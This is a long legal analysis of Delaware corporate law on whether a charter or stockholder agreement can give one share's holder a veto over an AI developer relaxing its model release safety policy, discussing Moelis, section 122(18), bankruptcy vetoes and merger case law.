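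Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, added in 2024, allows a corporation to agree by contract to obtain a stockholder's consent before taking specified actions. A court may not enforce such a term against the corporation if it would be contrary to Delaware law in a charter. The legislature is unlikely to have combined these two rules if it thought that Delaware's public policy ruled out consent rights in charters generally.

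### Duties that a charter cannot waive

Fiduciary duties are the other main limit. Vice Chancellor Laster (2023), in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P., et al. v. Rich, et al*, considered how far investors can agree to loosen them. Several venture funds had invested almost $39 million in Fugue, a cloud security company. In 2021, after a failed attempt to sell itself, Fugue raised about $8 million from a group led by George Rich. The deal required the funds to sign a voting agreement, in which they promised to support any later sale that met eight conditions and not to sue Rich or his associates over it, even for breach of fiduciary duty.

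A potential buyer contacted the company within months. Two independent directors resigned, leaving three directors: Rich, another investor and the chief executive. The three approved large option grants to themselves and a new issue of preferred stock at the old price. Rich and the other investor were among the buyers of that stock. Fugue then agreed to a sale for $120 million, and the funds sued despite their promise not to.

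Laster held that the promise was not invalid on its face, because sophisticated investors had made it in a negotiated contract and it covered only one specified kind of transaction. But it could not protect anyone from liability for intentional wrongdoing, and the facts alleged could support a finding of bad faith, so he let the case continue.

A charter can change fiduciary duties less freely than this contract could. The state creates the corporation by issuing its charter, and Laster concluded that parties who want to change fiduciary duties in a charter "should need express authority from the state". The DGCL grants such authority sparingly. Section 102(b)(7) allows a charter to limit damages for some breaches, and section 122(17) allows a corporation to give up its claim to specified business opportunities.

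Laster contrasted the Fugue agreement with the charter term in *Totta v. CCSB Financial* (2022). CCSB, a small bank's holding company, had a charter that capped any stockholder's voting power at 10% in an election and made the board's good-faith interpretation of the cap "conclusive and binding". During a contested election, the directors decided that the cap also applied to stockholders acting together, which defeated the challengers. Chancellor McCormick held that the charter could not exempt that decision from the court's usual review of directors who interfere with an election.

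The sample clause takes one option away from the directors without waiving any of their duties, which still apply when they choose among the others. *Totta* does matter if a drafter wants to improve the clause by naming someone to decide whether a change relaxes the policy. The charter could assign that decision to a board committee, but it could not make the committee's finding immune from review. Directors who called an obvious relaxation a "clarification" could still be challenged in court.

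### Bankruptcy and federal policy

*Sterling* tests a charter against Delaware law, but federal law can also make a consent right unenforceable. Courts have disagreed about whether it does so when a charter requires preferred stockholders' consent to a bankruptcy filing.

In *Franchise Services of North America* (2018), a car-rental company had sold preferred stock to an investment bank's subsidiary for $15 million, and the company's charter gave that stockholder a veto over bankruptcy. The bank also claimed that the company owed it fees. The company filed for bankruptcy without asking the stockholder for consent, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of its petition. The judges found nothing in federal law that stops a genuine stockholder from voting against bankruptcy merely because it is also a creditor. They distinguished such a stockholder from a lender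 that takes a token share to keep a borrower out of bankruptcy.

The Delaware bankruptcy court reached the opposite result in *Pace Industries* (2020). Pace ran short of cash during the pandemic and filed for bankruptcy despite its preferred stockholders' veto. Judge Mary Walrath refused to dismiss the case, holding that the veto conflicted with a federal public policy that protects a company's access to bankruptcy, even though the objectors were investors and not lenders. She also thought that, in those circumstances, a stockholder with such a veto would owe fiduciary duties under Delaware law.

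The two decisions are hard to reconcile. The Fifth Circuit asked whether the holder was a real investor, while Walrath focused more on how the veto would affect a company that needed relief. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, a lender holding a Class S share with almost no economic value would probably struggle to use it to block a bankruptcy.

But the sample clause does not restrict bankruptcy filings, and federal law gives companies no general right to release an AI model comparable to their right to seek protection from creditors. If the release policy ruins the company, the board can still file for bankruptcy. A drafter should not add a bankruptcy veto to the Class S share, because it would raise a dispute that the safety veto avoids.

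### How much can one holder veto?

No section of the DGCL limits the number or importance of the decisions for which a charter can require a share class's consent. One way to compare vetoes is to ask what the board could still do if the holder refused every request.

| Charter term | What the board could still do | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 75% stockholder vote to issue stock | Run the business with existing capital, or borrow | Upheld in *Stroud* |
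| Sample clause | Run the business, release any model the policy allows, tighten the policy | No decision on such a clause |
| Consent to every model release | Develop models and sell the existing ones | Less certain |
| Consent to almost all business | Very little | New York enforced a contract version in *Zion*; doubtful in an ordinary Delaware charter |

The last row is doubtful mainly because it separates power from duty, not because the list is long. Section 141(a) lets a charter give the board's powers to other people, who then take on the board's duties. A holder with a veto over everything can stop the company from acting but has no duty to run it, and the directors who do have that duty can't act if the holder objects. An opponent could plausibly argue that this violates a policy implicit in the DGCL, that some accountable person must be able to manage the business.

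Under the Delaware opinion in *Moelis* (2024), contracts and other arrangements outside the charter violate section 141(a) if they deprive the board of "a significant portion" of its authority. That rule does not apply to charter terms. Under the ruling, a charter can therefore take more authority from the board than a contract can, but the opinion does not settle whether it can take all of it.

The sample clause is far from this extreme when the company adopts it, because if the holder refuses consent, the company continues under a policy that its own board or management chose. But the clause could become much more restrictive over time without any change to the charter. For example, the policy might allow release only if outside testers fail to defeat a model's safeguards. If the testers become so skilled that they always succeed, the policy bars every new model, and the company can release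 one only if the holder consents to relaxing the policy.

The board can also enlarge the veto, because it can tighten the policy alone but needs the holder's consent to loosen it. Directors who expected to lose an election could adopt an extreme policy just before the vote, and their successors would need the holder's consent to reverse it. *Quickturn* involved a similar problem. There, the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a device that restricted newly elected directors for six months. Unlike that device, the veto would be in the charter, but the outgoing directors would have chosen how far it reached. A court could set aside the last-minute change as inequitable without striking down the veto clause. A drafter could reduce the risk by letting the board reverse any tightening within a year without consent, although the holder then couldn't block the removal of a new safeguard during that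 year.

A policy that nobody outside the company can read creates a further problem. In *Seavitt*, the judge explained that a charter may not incorporate a private agreement because companies file their charters publicly so that anyone can determine what they authorise, prohibit or limit. Even if section 102(d) allows the clause to refer to an outside policy, a reader of the charter cannot tell what the company has forbidden itself to do if that policy is secret. Copying the policy into the charter would solve this, but every change, including a stricter test, would then need a charter amendment. It would be simpler for the clause to cover only a published policy and to require the company to publish each new version.

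### Could the clause require the company to break the law?

In nearly every case, the clause can only make the company hold a model back, and the law seldom requires a company to release one. Suppose a new secrecy law forbids the company to show its models to the outside testers the policy requires, and the holder refuses to remove the tests from the policy. Not releasing the model may be commercially disastrous, but it allows the company to obey both the secrecy law and its charter.

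The veto conflicts with the law only if a law or an order compels a release. For example, a regulator might order the company to replace a dangerous model with a corrected version within 48 hours, even though the policy requires two weeks of testing before any release. The company could comply without relaxing the policy if withdrawing the old model would satisfy the order. But if hospitals depend on the model and the order requires continuous service, the board would have to release the corrected version, with or without the veto holder's consent.

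A holder who asked a court to enforce the veto against a binding order should lose, because mandatory state law overrides the charter, as Strine noted in *Jones Apparel*, and so does valid federal law. That conflict would not invalidate the whole clause, because under *Salzberg* a rare unlawful application does not defeat a term that can operate lawfully in other cases.

Drafters often deal with such conflicts by adding "to the fullest extent permitted by law". Blue Apron's charter had those words and the other two companies' charters did not, but the Delaware Supreme Court treated the difference as immaterial to its decision. For the sample clause, a specific exception would be more useful to officers facing a 48-hour deadline. It could allow a release without consent if a law or binding order requires the release and the company cannot lawfully comply by withholding or withdrawing the model.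 It should cover only the required release, so that one emergency order does not permanently relax the policy.

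## Putting the veto in a contract: the Moelis case and the 2024 statute

A developer could also leave its charter unchanged and promise the veto in a stockholder agreement. This is quicker, because the board can sign a contract without a stockholder vote or a state filing. Until recently it was legally risky. In 2024, the Court of Chancery struck down most of a stockholder agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder. The Delaware legislature authorised such agreements within months, and in 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling. The case also matters for charter vetoes, because both courts compared the agreement with what a charter could have done.

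### What Ken Moelis could block

Ken Moelis founded the bank Moelis & Company in 2007, ran it as chief executive and chairman, and took it public in April 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed a stockholder agreement with Moelis and three entities he controlled, which its prospectus had disclosed to investors. The agreement barred the board from approving eighteen kinds of action, or any plan for one, without his prior approval. The table condenses the full list that Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) set out in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*.

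| What needed Moelis's prior approval | Kind of decision |
|---|---|
| Merger, sale of the company, liquidation or bankruptcy | Structural |
| Amending the charter, the bylaws or a related partnership agreement; renaming the company | Structural |
| Issuing preferred stock, or other stock with 3% or more of the votes | Structural |
| Paying dividends; adopting a rights plan, a defence against takeovers | Structural |
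| Borrowing more than $20 million | Partly operational |
| Deals with insiders that federal rules require the company to disclose | Partly operational |
| Investing more than $20 million | **Operational** |
| Entering a new line of business that needs more than $20 million | **Operational** |
| Appointing or removing senior officers | **Operational** |
| Adopting the annual budget and business plans | **Operational** |
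| Signing or materially changing a material contract | **Operational** |
| Starting or settling a material lawsuit | **Operational** |
| Changing the tax year or financial year | **Operational** |

None of these items mentions internal policies, so the board could presumably have changed a policy without Moelis's approval, unless the change belonged in the annual business plan. Moelis could also name candidates for a majority of the board seats, and the board had to recommend them to the stockholders regardless of its own view of them.

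Moelis sold stock but still had all eighteen approval rights when Laster ruled. Moelis controlled 96.8% of the votes after the public offering and fell below 50% in February 2021. By the time of the ruling, he held 40.4% of the votes and about 6.5% of the equity.

### The Court of Chancery's two-step test

A West Palm Beach firefighters' pension fund, which had bought shares in November 2014, sued in March 2023. It argued that the agreement violated section 141(a) because the agreement took management of the company away from the board and was not in the charter.

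The company replied that every contract limits a board's freedom. A company that promises to buy only from one supplier cannot buy from another, and a lender may forbid a borrower to pay dividends. If Moelis's rights were unlawful, the company argued, then so were these contracts. Laster compared this argument to the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which one more grain of wheat never turns a few grains into a heap, so it seems that no heap can exist. People can still tell a heap from a grain, and he thought courts could likewise distinguish between contracts.

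His test has two steps. A court first decides whether the disputed term belongs to the corporation's internal governance or to an outside commercial deal, because section 141(a) restricts only internal arrangements. Laster listed seven factors that help distinguish the two, none of them decisive. Suppose a bank lends money to an AI developer and forbids dividends until the developer repays. The bank is an outsider, the ban protects a real loan and ends with repayment, and the usual remedy for a breach is damages. In the Moelis agreement, by contrast, the other party was the company's founder and chief executive. The company's lawyers could point to no underlying deal that explained the vetoes, the board could not end the agreement, and a court could hardly enforce it except by an order to act or not to act.

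If the term is part of internal governance, the court then asks how much it restricts the directors. Laster took the standard from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), in which six stockholders agreed that the eight directors they had chosen would vote as a block. All eight had to vote for whatever seven of them supported, and an arbitrator decided if seven could not agree. The Court of Chancery held this voting arrangement invalid. Under *Abercrombie*, an agreement fails if it removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own judgement on management matters, or if it tends to limit substantially their freedom to decide "matters of management policy".

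The company argued that Moelis's vetoes left the directors free to vote as they liked, and that he had never used one. Laster rejected both points. He quoted a law professor's remark that "the power to review is the power to decide", and reasoned that a board in this position could only propose options for Moelis to approve. He thought nearly ten years without a disagreement suggested that the directors had avoided proposals Moelis would dislike. He held the eighteen approval rights invalid as a group. He also struck down the company's promises to recommend Moelis's candidates, fill vacancies with them, give them a proportionate share of committee seats and keep the board to eleven members. But he upheld Moelis's right to propose candidates and have the company nominate them.

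Laster left open whether a smaller set of vetoes could survive in a contract. An agreement containing only the sample clause would have been part of internal governance, and it is hard to predict whether a court would have upheld it under *Abercrombie*. Some of the decisions he relied on had struck down restrictions on a single subject, such as a bylaw that let stockholders replace the chief executive, and an AI developer's release policy is surely a matter of management policy. The clause's opening words, "The Corporation shall not", would not have saved the agreement either, because Laster treated a ban on the company as a ban on the board when the subject requires a board decision.

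### What Laster said a charter could do

Laster objected to Moelis putting his rights in a contract rather than the charter. He wrote that Moelis "could have accomplished the vast majority of what he wanted" through the charter. Even in 2024, the board could have issued Moelis preferred stock with many of the same rights, because the charter already authorised the board to create such stock and set its terms. The new class "could consist of a single golden share". Its terms would become part of the charter and would therefore comply with section 141(a).

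This comes close to describing the Class S share, and seven of the eighteen items on the list Laster was discussing were operational. His remarks carry less weight than a ruling, since Moelis had no such share and nobody had asked the court to uphold one. Laster gave the usual caution about the DGCL's mandatory rules. He added that it is unclear whether a charter could require a stockholder's approval before the board acts on a merger, because the statute requires the board to act first and the stockholders to vote afterwards. The sample clause also requires prior consent, but no statute sets an order of steps for changing a release policy.

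### Section 122(18)

The governor signed the legislature's response on July 17, 2024, according to Law360. It added section 122(18) to the Delaware Code, which gives every corporation the power to make governance contracts with its current or prospective stockholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a). In such a contract, the corporation may agree to:

- restrict or prohibit specified actions of its own;
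- obtain the approval or consent of one or more persons or bodies before it takes specified actions;
- promise that it, or other persons or bodies, will take or refrain from specified actions.

The corporation must receive something in return, but the board sets the minimum, and the other party's agreement to do or not do something can count.

A contractual version of the sample clause fits the statute's permission for consent rights almost exactly, and the text does not limit "actions" to structural transactions. The contract can also require consent from someone other than the stockholder who signs it. For example, a venture fund could sign an agreement requiring an outside safety institute's approval for any relaxation of the release policy. If the institute were neither a current nor a prospective stockholder, it could not itself be the other party to a contract under section 122(18).

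The section's proviso, which bars enforcement of a term that Delaware law would forbid in a charter, also bars enforcement of a term that conflicts with the company's own charter. (The comparison with Delaware law has one exception, for the rules on where stockholders may bring internal corporate claims.)

The proviso alone might have undone much of the permission. The DGCL gives the board specific powers over many subjects, including dividends, so an opponent could argue that a veto over dividends contradicts the section that empowers the directors to declare them. To prevent this argument, the legislature added that, for the purposes of the proviso, a restriction is not contrary to Delaware law or the charter merely because a provision in either "authorizes or empowers the board of directors" to take the restricted action.

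The statute suggests that a charter can grant operational vetoes. If Delaware law prevented a charter from giving a stockholder a veto over budgets or hiring executives, the proviso would make contractual vetoes over those subjects unenforceable too. The legislature would then have failed to protect a central part of the kind of agreement that prompted it to pass the statute.

An opponent of charter vetoes could reply that the added sentence applies "solely" for purposes of the proviso, so perhaps the legislature meant to let a contract restrict a specific board power even when a charter may not. That would be odd, because charters rank above contracts, and it would revive the theory that Strine rejected in *Jones Apparel*. More likely, the drafters just wanted to settle the point for the contracts they were writing about. The reply is weak against the sample clause anyway, since no section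 gives the board a specific power over release policies.

### The argument over the amendment

The DealLawyers.com post *Stockholders Agreements* (2026) calls the resulting changes to the DGCL "significant & controversial". Much of the argument against section 122(18) appears in Laster's opinion, which he wrote before the legislature acted. In it, he defended the rule that restrictions on the board belong in the charter.

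One of Laster's reasons was publicity. He cited Jill Fisch, a law professor, who argues that governance terms in a charter are easier for outsiders to see, for courts to clarify and for other companies to copy. A private company that grants a veto under section 122(18) need not file it with the state, so employees, customers and later investors may not know that it exists.

Another concern is that control can outlast ownership. Laster cited research by the law professor Gabriel Rauterberg on the growing use of stockholder agreements to keep favoured stockholders in control. Founders and early investors sign an agreement shortly before a public offering, sell much of their stock over the following years and keep their vetoes. Section 122(18) does not require a veto holder to keep a minimum stake. But a golden share in a charter separates control from ownership from the first day, so the objection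 applies to vetoes without ownership in both charters and contracts.

The amendment also treats stockholders unevenly. In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a bylaw may regulate directors' decision-making process but may not dictate specific business decisions. Section 122(18) covers contracts and leaves that rule in place. If investors with 60% of an AI developer's stock passed a bylaw forbidding the board to relax its release policy, the bylaw would probably be invalid. But the board could contractually give one favoured investor a veto over the same decision. Laster objected that under the company's approach, corporations could "eat their cake and still have it", using section 141(a) against ordinary stockholders and ignoring it for insiders.

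The first argument for the amendment is that it makes the law more certain. Moelis's lawyers argued that the fund's theory endangered thousands of stockholder and credit agreements. Laster thought that few companies used agreements like Moelis's, relative to the size of the market, but he acknowledged that the line between governance and commerce was open to dispute, especially in merger agreements. He also suggested more than once that the legislature could clarify what stockholder agreements may do. Under section 122(18), a court can uphold a stockholder's consent right without first deciding whether the contract is really about governance.

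Supporters can also argue that the old rule protected little, since the same investor could get nearly the same veto through the charter. Although a charter amendment requires a stockholder vote, Laster suggested that Moelis could have issued a new share under authority the board already had, which would not have required a vote.

Directors' fiduciary duties also limit such contracts. In *Sample v. Morgan* (2007), the Court of Chancery considered a company's promise not to issue stock for five years without one investor's consent. The court declined to hold the promise illegal, reasoning that judges should police such contracts through directors' fiduciary duties. Laster rejected that approach as contrary to most precedents, but the legislature has since moved the law towards it. Section 122(18) does not waive directors' duties, so a stockholder could still sue directors who gave away a veto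 to protect their own jobs.

For a veto over safety, the loss of publicity seems the most serious objection, because outsiders cannot tell whether the commitment is still in force.

### The Delaware Supreme Court's reversal

The company had also argued that the fund sued too late. This defence, called laches, defeats a claim if the plaintiff delayed unreasonably and the delay harmed the defendant. Laster (2024) had rejected it in a separate opinion eleven days before his ruling on the agreement. He held that delay cannot validate a void act, and that in any case the violation continued for as long as the agreement restricted the board. Otherwise, he warned, a company could adopt five-year terms for directors in violation of the statute, and nobody could challenge their validity once three years had passed without a lawsuit.

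The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower court on January 20, 2026, in an opinion by Justice Gary Traynor, as Bloomberg Law's *Moelis Founder's Veto Rights Restored by Delaware Top Court* (2026) reports. The justices held that the disputed terms were at most voidable, so the defence of delay was available. They treated the signing of the agreement in 2014 as a single event with lasting effects, and the claim arose then. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, explains that the court borrowed a three-year limit from a Delaware statute of limitations, and the fund had sued nearly nine years after the signing. According to Hoggatt and colleagues, the court found the delay unexplained and presumed that having to defend such an old claim would harm the company.

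The justices did not decide whether Moelis's rights violated section 141(a), so they neither approved nor rejected Laster's two-step test. Bloomberg Law's *Moelis Opinion Channels Musk, Skirts Merits Ruling* (2026) criticised them for avoiding the section 141(a) question. The justices also did not apply section 122(18), because the legislature had excluded lawsuits already pending when the amendment took effect.

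### Why a lawful route mattered

To decide whether the terms were void, the court asked whether the fund had shown that there were "no lawful means by which Moelis could accomplish its desired governance arrangements". The justices drew this test partly from *Nevins v. Bryan* (2005), in which a company gave two days' notice of a special meeting although its bylaws required ten. The company could have achieved the same results with proper notice, so its actions at the meeting were voidable rather than void.

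Moelis & Company also could have created the vetoes lawfully, by putting them in its charter. The law firm Reed Smith gives a charter amendment as an example of a lawful way to do this. If no charter could have contained the vetoes, they would have been void, the delay would not have mattered, and the court would have had to decide whether the agreement was valid.

The Delaware Supreme Court's decision therefore depended on its holding that a charter may contain these vetoes, including those over budgets, senior officers, contracts and lawsuits. That makes the decision strong support for operational vetoes in charters, and stronger than Laster's remarks in 2024. It also reduces the doubt about charters that make almost all business depend on one holder's consent. Laster had described Moelis's list as covering "virtually everything the Board can do", and the justices still held that a charter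 could have achieved the same arrangement.

This support is limited because the court was considering a hypothetical charter and put the burden on the fund to show that no lawful route existed. The justices also stressed that they were expressing no opinion on whether the actual agreement's terms were valid. A judge reviewing a real charter veto might find a problem that nobody raised in *Moelis*, such as the way the holder uses the veto. But a trial judge could hardly rule that a charter may never give a stockholder a veto over an operational decision.

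### How Dollens v. Goosehead read the decision

Laster had to apply the reversal himself a few months later, in a case about Goosehead, an insurance business that Mark and Robyn Jones had co-founded and taken public in 2018. The founders and some other early owners signed an agreement that required their approval for seven kinds of action, including large acquisitions, entry into a material new line of business, and most significant decisions about senior officers. The rights lasted while the group held at least 10% of the common stock.

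In September 2022, the company made the founders' thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer. The stock fell more than 21% in a day, losing over $243 million of market value, and a stockholder sued to have the approval rights declared void.

The two sides agreed on a settlement that removed the hiring and dismissal of senior officers from the list of decisions that needed the holders' approval. It also added a "fiduciary out", which lets the board act without that approval if it reasonably determines that its duties require this. At a hearing in February 2024, Laster worried that he could not approve the deal, because not even a court can validate a void term. The parties then put the case on hold until the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Moelis*.

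Laster (2026) approved the settlement in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* on June 30, 2026. He described the higher court's test as new and named it the doctrine of "hypothetical legal significance", a play on the older Delaware doctrine of independent legal significance. The older doctrine lets a company reach a result by one statutory route even if another route to the same result is closed. Under the new doctrine, an act that violates the statute is not void if the company could have reached the same result lawfully, even though it never tried.

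Laster pointed out that *Nevins* had involved a defect in procedure, whereas the objection to Moelis's agreement concerned its substance. He still welcomed the new test, because a void act can undermine everything a company later does in reliance on it. For example, if an issue of stock is void, the votes cast with that stock and the election of the directors it supported may also be void.

He also stressed that voidable does not mean valid. A voidable term takes effect provisionally, and a stockholder who sues in time may still persuade a court to annul it. The company can defend the term or repair it, for example by ratification.

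An earlier Court of Chancery decision, *Wagner v. BRP Group* (2024), held that approval rights over charter amendments and major transactions conflicted with specific sections of the DGCL as well as section 141(a). In the footnote most important to charter drafters, Laster indicated that he would not have expected a charter to cure those conflicts, but he read the Delaware Supreme Court as having held "broadly" that nothing in the DGCL prevents such terms from appearing in a charter under section 102(b)(1). If a charter may contain even those vetoes, a veto over a release policy should be easier to defend, because no specific section governs release policies.

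### Charter or contract for the sample clause

Since 2024, a developer has been able to give the Class S holder a veto through either its charter or a contract. OpenAI, for example, has granted an approval right by contract. The choice affects how visible and durable the veto is, and what happens if the company ignores it.

| | Veto in the charter | Veto in a stockholder agreement |
|---|---|---|
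| Public filing | The company files it with the state, and anyone can get a copy | No state filing, though a public company may have to disclose it |
| Who must agree to a change | The board and the stockholders, usually including the Class S holder | The company and the holder |
| Whom it binds | The corporation, its directors and officers, and all present and future stockholders | The corporation and the holder |
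| Exposure to challenge | A mandatory rule or settled public policy | The same limits, plus conflict with the charter or failure to meet the terms of section 122(18) |

A veto in a contract is easier to abandon quietly than one in the charter. Suppose the Class S holder is a foundation that runs short of money, and the developer offers it a large donation to end the agreement. The two parties could simply sign a termination, and outsiders might never find out. If the veto were in the charter, the foundation could still sell its consent to one particular change, but the veto would still apply to the next. To remove it, the company would have to hold a vote and file a public amendment.

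The stockholders, acting with the board, may also be able to override the contract by amending the charter, because section 122(18) makes a contract term unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter. The amendment could say that only the board may have any say over the release policy. An amendment that only empowered the board to change the policy would not be enough, given the sentence about provisions that authorise or empower the board. A careful holder would insist that the contract also forbid such amendments, though a court might have to decide whether that promise could be enforced after the charter had changed.

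If the developer relaxes the policy without consent, a holder whose veto is only in a contract can sue it for breach. Section 122(18) leaves the remedy to the law that governs the contract. Damages would be of little use, because the holder of one share with almost no economic value loses almost no money when the developer releases a dangerous model. The holder needs a court order before the release, because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. In *Moelis*, Laster noted the same difficulty with damages.

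A charter veto gives the holder a firmer claim than a contractual veto, but acting quickly matters just as much. Under Section 124 of the DGCL, a corporation's act is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to do it, although a stockholder may sue to stop the act. If the sample clause counts as a limit on the corporation's power, customers who bought access to the model could probably keep their contracts, while the Class S holder could ask a court to block the release.

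It is less clear whether the forbidden change to the policy would be void. In *Moelis*, the Delaware Supreme Court included acts "specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter" among void acts, and relaxing the policy without the holder's consent seems to fit that description. But the company could have lawfully made the same change with consent, which suggests under the court's test that the change is only voidable. In that case, the holder could lose the right to object by waiting too long.

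A stockholder's delay in suing can also protect the veto. The fund lost in *Moelis* because it sued nearly nine years after the company disclosed the agreement. A developer that kept its stockholder agreement secret would find it much harder to argue that a stockholder should have sued earlier.

A developer can put the veto itself in the charter and use a contract for practical terms, such as how much notice the holder receives and which test results it may see. Because of *Seavitt*, the drafter would have to write the essential terms into the charter and could not refer to the contract for them. As a stopgap, the board could also grant the veto by contract at once and promise to ask the stockholders for a charter amendment at their next meeting.

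## Writing the veto into the terms of a share

Section 141(a) would let a charter give the veto to a named person, such as the head of a safety institute, instead of attaching it to a share. But the board and a majority of the stockholders could ordinarily amend the charter later to remove that person. If the veto is a right of a class of stock, the holders of that class get their own vote on any amendment that would take it away. When the class consists of one share, as U.S. Steel's Class G does, its holder can block the amendment alone.

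Section 151(a), in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends*, permits classes and series of stock with "voting powers, full or limited" and "other special rights". A right to approve one kind of policy change could count as either a limited voting power or a special right. The section's main condition is that the charter, or a board resolution it authorises, must state the right.

### Two routes to a new share

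A new company can include the Class S share in its original charter. Section 241 lets the directors amend the charter by themselves until the company receives its first payment for stock.

A company that already has investors can amend its charter under section 242 of the Delaware Code, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*. The board adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment, declares it advisable and puts it to the stockholders. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The company then files the amendment with the state, and the board issues the share. Under section 152, the board can accept "any benefit to the corporation" as payment, so a non-profit safety institute would not need to invest much money.

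The statute gives an existing class its own vote only if a charter amendment changes the number or par value of its shares or makes its rights worse. Creating a Class S share probably does none of these things to the preferred stock, whose holders keep every right they had. But venture charters usually give preferred stockholders vetoes over charter amendments and new stock. A developer with several rounds of investors would therefore probably need their consent, and they may want something in return for accepting slower releases.

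The other route avoids a new stockholder vote. Section 102(a)(4), in the Delaware Code's *Contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024), lets a charter authorise preferred stock and leave the board to set the terms later, which lawyers call blank-check preferred stock. The charter must grant this authority expressly. In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, Chief Justice Veasey (1998) recalled that the Delaware Supreme Court had earlier found a general reservation clause insufficient. If the board has the authority, it adopts a resolution stating the share's terms, files a copy with the state in a certificate of designations, and issues the share. Under section 151(g), the certificate amends the charter when it takes effect. Laster said the Moelis board could have used this route.

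Existing investors may still be able to block the new share. The NVCA form lets the parties exempt junior stock from the preferred stockholders' veto over new shares, and a Class S share with no dividend and no claim on the company's assets would be junior to theirs. But the investors could invoke their veto over charter amendments, because section 151(g) gives the certificate creating the share "the effect of amending" the charter, so a cautious company would ask for their consent.

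Terms that a board has set are also easier for a board to undo. Unless the original resolution provides otherwise, section 151(g) lets the board increase the number of shares in the series, up to the total that the charter authorises for the class. A hostile board could create two more Class S shares and issue them to allies. The sample clause requires consent from the holder of "the one outstanding" share, and with three outstanding, that phrase might not identify anyone. The resolution should therefore fix the number permanently at one. If the share returns to the company, the board can also file another certificate that removes the share's terms from the charter.

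If the charter makes the share redeemable at the company's option, as Section 151(b) allows, the board could buy out the veto whenever it became inconvenient. The section also allows redemption on a specified event, such as a sale of the share to a competitor. That could be useful, but the veto would end with the redemption unless the charter provided for a new holder.

### A few words about mergers

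Courts do not add to the rights stated in a share's terms. In *Rothschild International v. Liggett Group* (1984), the charter entitled preferred stockholders to $100 a share if the company liquidated. A buyer took over Liggett through a tender offer and a merger that paid these stockholders $70 a share. Quimbee's *Rothschild International Corp. v. Liggett Group, Inc* and LexPlug's *Rothschild International Corp. v. Liggett Group Inc* both summarize the facts, and LexPlug adds the rule that a cash merger is not a liquidation unless the charter defines it as one.

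Lawyers often call this approach strict construction. Veasey rejected that label in *Avatex* but kept the rule from *Rothschild* that stock preferences "must also be clearly expressed and will not be presumed".

*Avatex* depended on a few words about mergers. In April 1998, Avatex created a subsidiary called Xetava and announced a plan to merge into it. The merger would convert the preferred stock into Xetava common stock and eliminate Avatex's charter, including the preferred stockholders' protections. Xetava would take the name Avatex. The preferred stockholders would receive about 73% of the new common stock, although the plaintiffs alleged that the preferred stock held all of the company's value.

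One series of the preferred stock could veto any "amendment, alteration or repeal" of the charter that materially harmed the series, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Court of Chancery held that the veto did not apply. It relied on *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), which arose from the merger of Time and Warner. In that case, the court had found that the conversion of the shares in the merger caused the harm, not the charter amendment.

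Veasey reversed the decision because Warner's charter had not mentioned mergers in its veto over amendments. Avatex argued that the extra words in its own charter covered only a merger that Avatex survived with an amended charter. Veasey replied that this reading would make the word "consolidation" pointless, since a consolidation creates a new company and all the old charters lapse. He reasoned that the drafters must have meant to cover at least some transactions in which Avatex's charter disappeared, and that "repeal" fit that result.

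Four years later, Benchmark Capital, a venture firm, lost a case because the terms of its shares lacked similar words. It had put $25 million into junior preferred stock of Juniper Financial, a credit-card company. A Canadian bank, CIBC, then invested $145 million and gained control. By 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million, and only CIBC would provide it. The junior preferred stockholders could veto the authorisation or issue of senior stock, and any action that would materially and adversely change their rights. CIBC could waive these vetoes unless doing so would reduce the junior holders' economic rights.

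Juniper considered a charter amendment but arranged a merger instead because it realised the junior holders could block the amendment. A shell subsidiary would merge into Juniper, and the merger agreement would rewrite Juniper's charter. The junior holders' claim in a liquidation would fall from about $115 million to $15 million, and the whole financing would cut their equity from about 29% to 7%. In *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (2002), Vice Chancellor Noble refused to block the merger, ruling the day before it was due. He held that general wording about changes to the stock's rights, or about authorising senior stock, did not cover changes made through a merger. The parties had written the charter after *Avatex*, so he presumed they knew how to cover mergers.

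| What the preferred stockholders could vote on | Case | Did the vote apply to the merger? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful amendments to the charter | *Warner* (1989) | No |
| Harmful changes by charter amendment "or otherwise" | *Sullivan Money Management v. FLS Holdings* (1992) | No |
| Harmful amendments, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | *Avatex* (1998) | Yes |
| Harmful changes to their rights, and new senior stock | *Benchmark* (2002) | Probably not, at the preliminary stage |

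The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed *Benchmark* in 2003, and Business Law Today calls investors who lose their protections this way "Benchmarked". The circumstances favoured Juniper, which predicted that without the money it would have to liquidate. Benchmark did not seriously dispute that the junior holders would then get almost nothing. But Noble's reading of the charter did not depend on Juniper's distress, so a healthy company could use the same technique.

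### Reading a veto over a policy

Far less case law addresses vetoes over release policies than vetoes over mergers. In *Warner* and *Benchmark*, the charters' language resembled section 242(b)(2), and the judges assumed the drafters knew what those words covered. The DGCL has no comparable language about release policies, so a judge would have to interpret the sample clause as an ordinary contract, without presuming any right it does not state.

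That makes the clause's weakness over waivers more serious, because a court that refuses to presume rights might well decide that breaking a rule does not change it. The board could also reinterpret the policy without changing its text, for example by announcing that "outside testers" has always included contractors on the company's payroll. The word "release" is uncertain too, since a company might give a model to fifty corporate customers and call it a preview.

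Delaware courts have a rule that could help investors in some cases. If the drafter leaves a term hopelessly ambiguous in a way that could mislead a reasonable investor, the courts read it as that investor would expect. Veasey did not need the rule because he found Avatex's charter clear. In Noble's case, Benchmark, Juniper and CIBC had all helped to negotiate the charter, so he noted that he could not use the rule. A safety institute that negotiated the Class S terms would face the same difficulty.

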